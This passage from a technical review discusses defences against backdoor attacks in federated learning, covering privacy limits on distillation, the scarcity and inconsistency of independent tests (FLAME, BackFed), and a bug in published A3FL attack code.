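In principle, several servers could run the whole defence on encrypted models that none of them can read, but this is much slower than ordinary arithmetic. It might be practical for the 10 billion operations in DROP's clustering, but hardly for the millions of forward passes in distillation. Distillation is therefore the hardest part of DROP to keep under strong privacy requirements, and on photographs it is the part that stops the stealthiest attacks.

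### Few independent tests

Most of the figures for these defences come from the researchers who proposed them. Fang and Chen's tests of FedDF and FedRAD against backdoors remain a rare exception, though those methods were not designed to stop backdoors. The BackFed benchmark was meant to compare attacks and defences under the same conditions. Its 2025 paper covers 14 attacks and 17 defences, but none of the 13 defences in its main comparisons uses distillation.

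Independent tests of the same defence can give very different results. Gai and colleagues reported that FLAME limited the success rate of a simple patch attack on CIFAR-10 to 3.55%. Dao and colleagues ran a similar attack with 10% of clients malicious and data split at α = 0.5. It succeeded 84.2% of the time against FLAME, which caught only 11.5% of the malicious updates. The two set-ups differ in many ways, but a server operator could not know which result to expect.

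Dao and colleagues also found errors in published attack code. The code for A3FL, an attack used to test both RKD and SD-CSFL, allowed poisoned images to have impossible pixel values. Correcting this made the attack much weaker. If Alharbi and colleagues used the uncorrected code, their defences withstood an attack stronger than any real client could carry out.

The BackFed benchmark gives the server no clean data, so it could not test DROP or RKD unless they were modified. It could test FilterFL, which needs no clean data. BackFed also assumes that the server can read every client's update, which would help all three defences, so it would not measure how they perform with secure aggregation.
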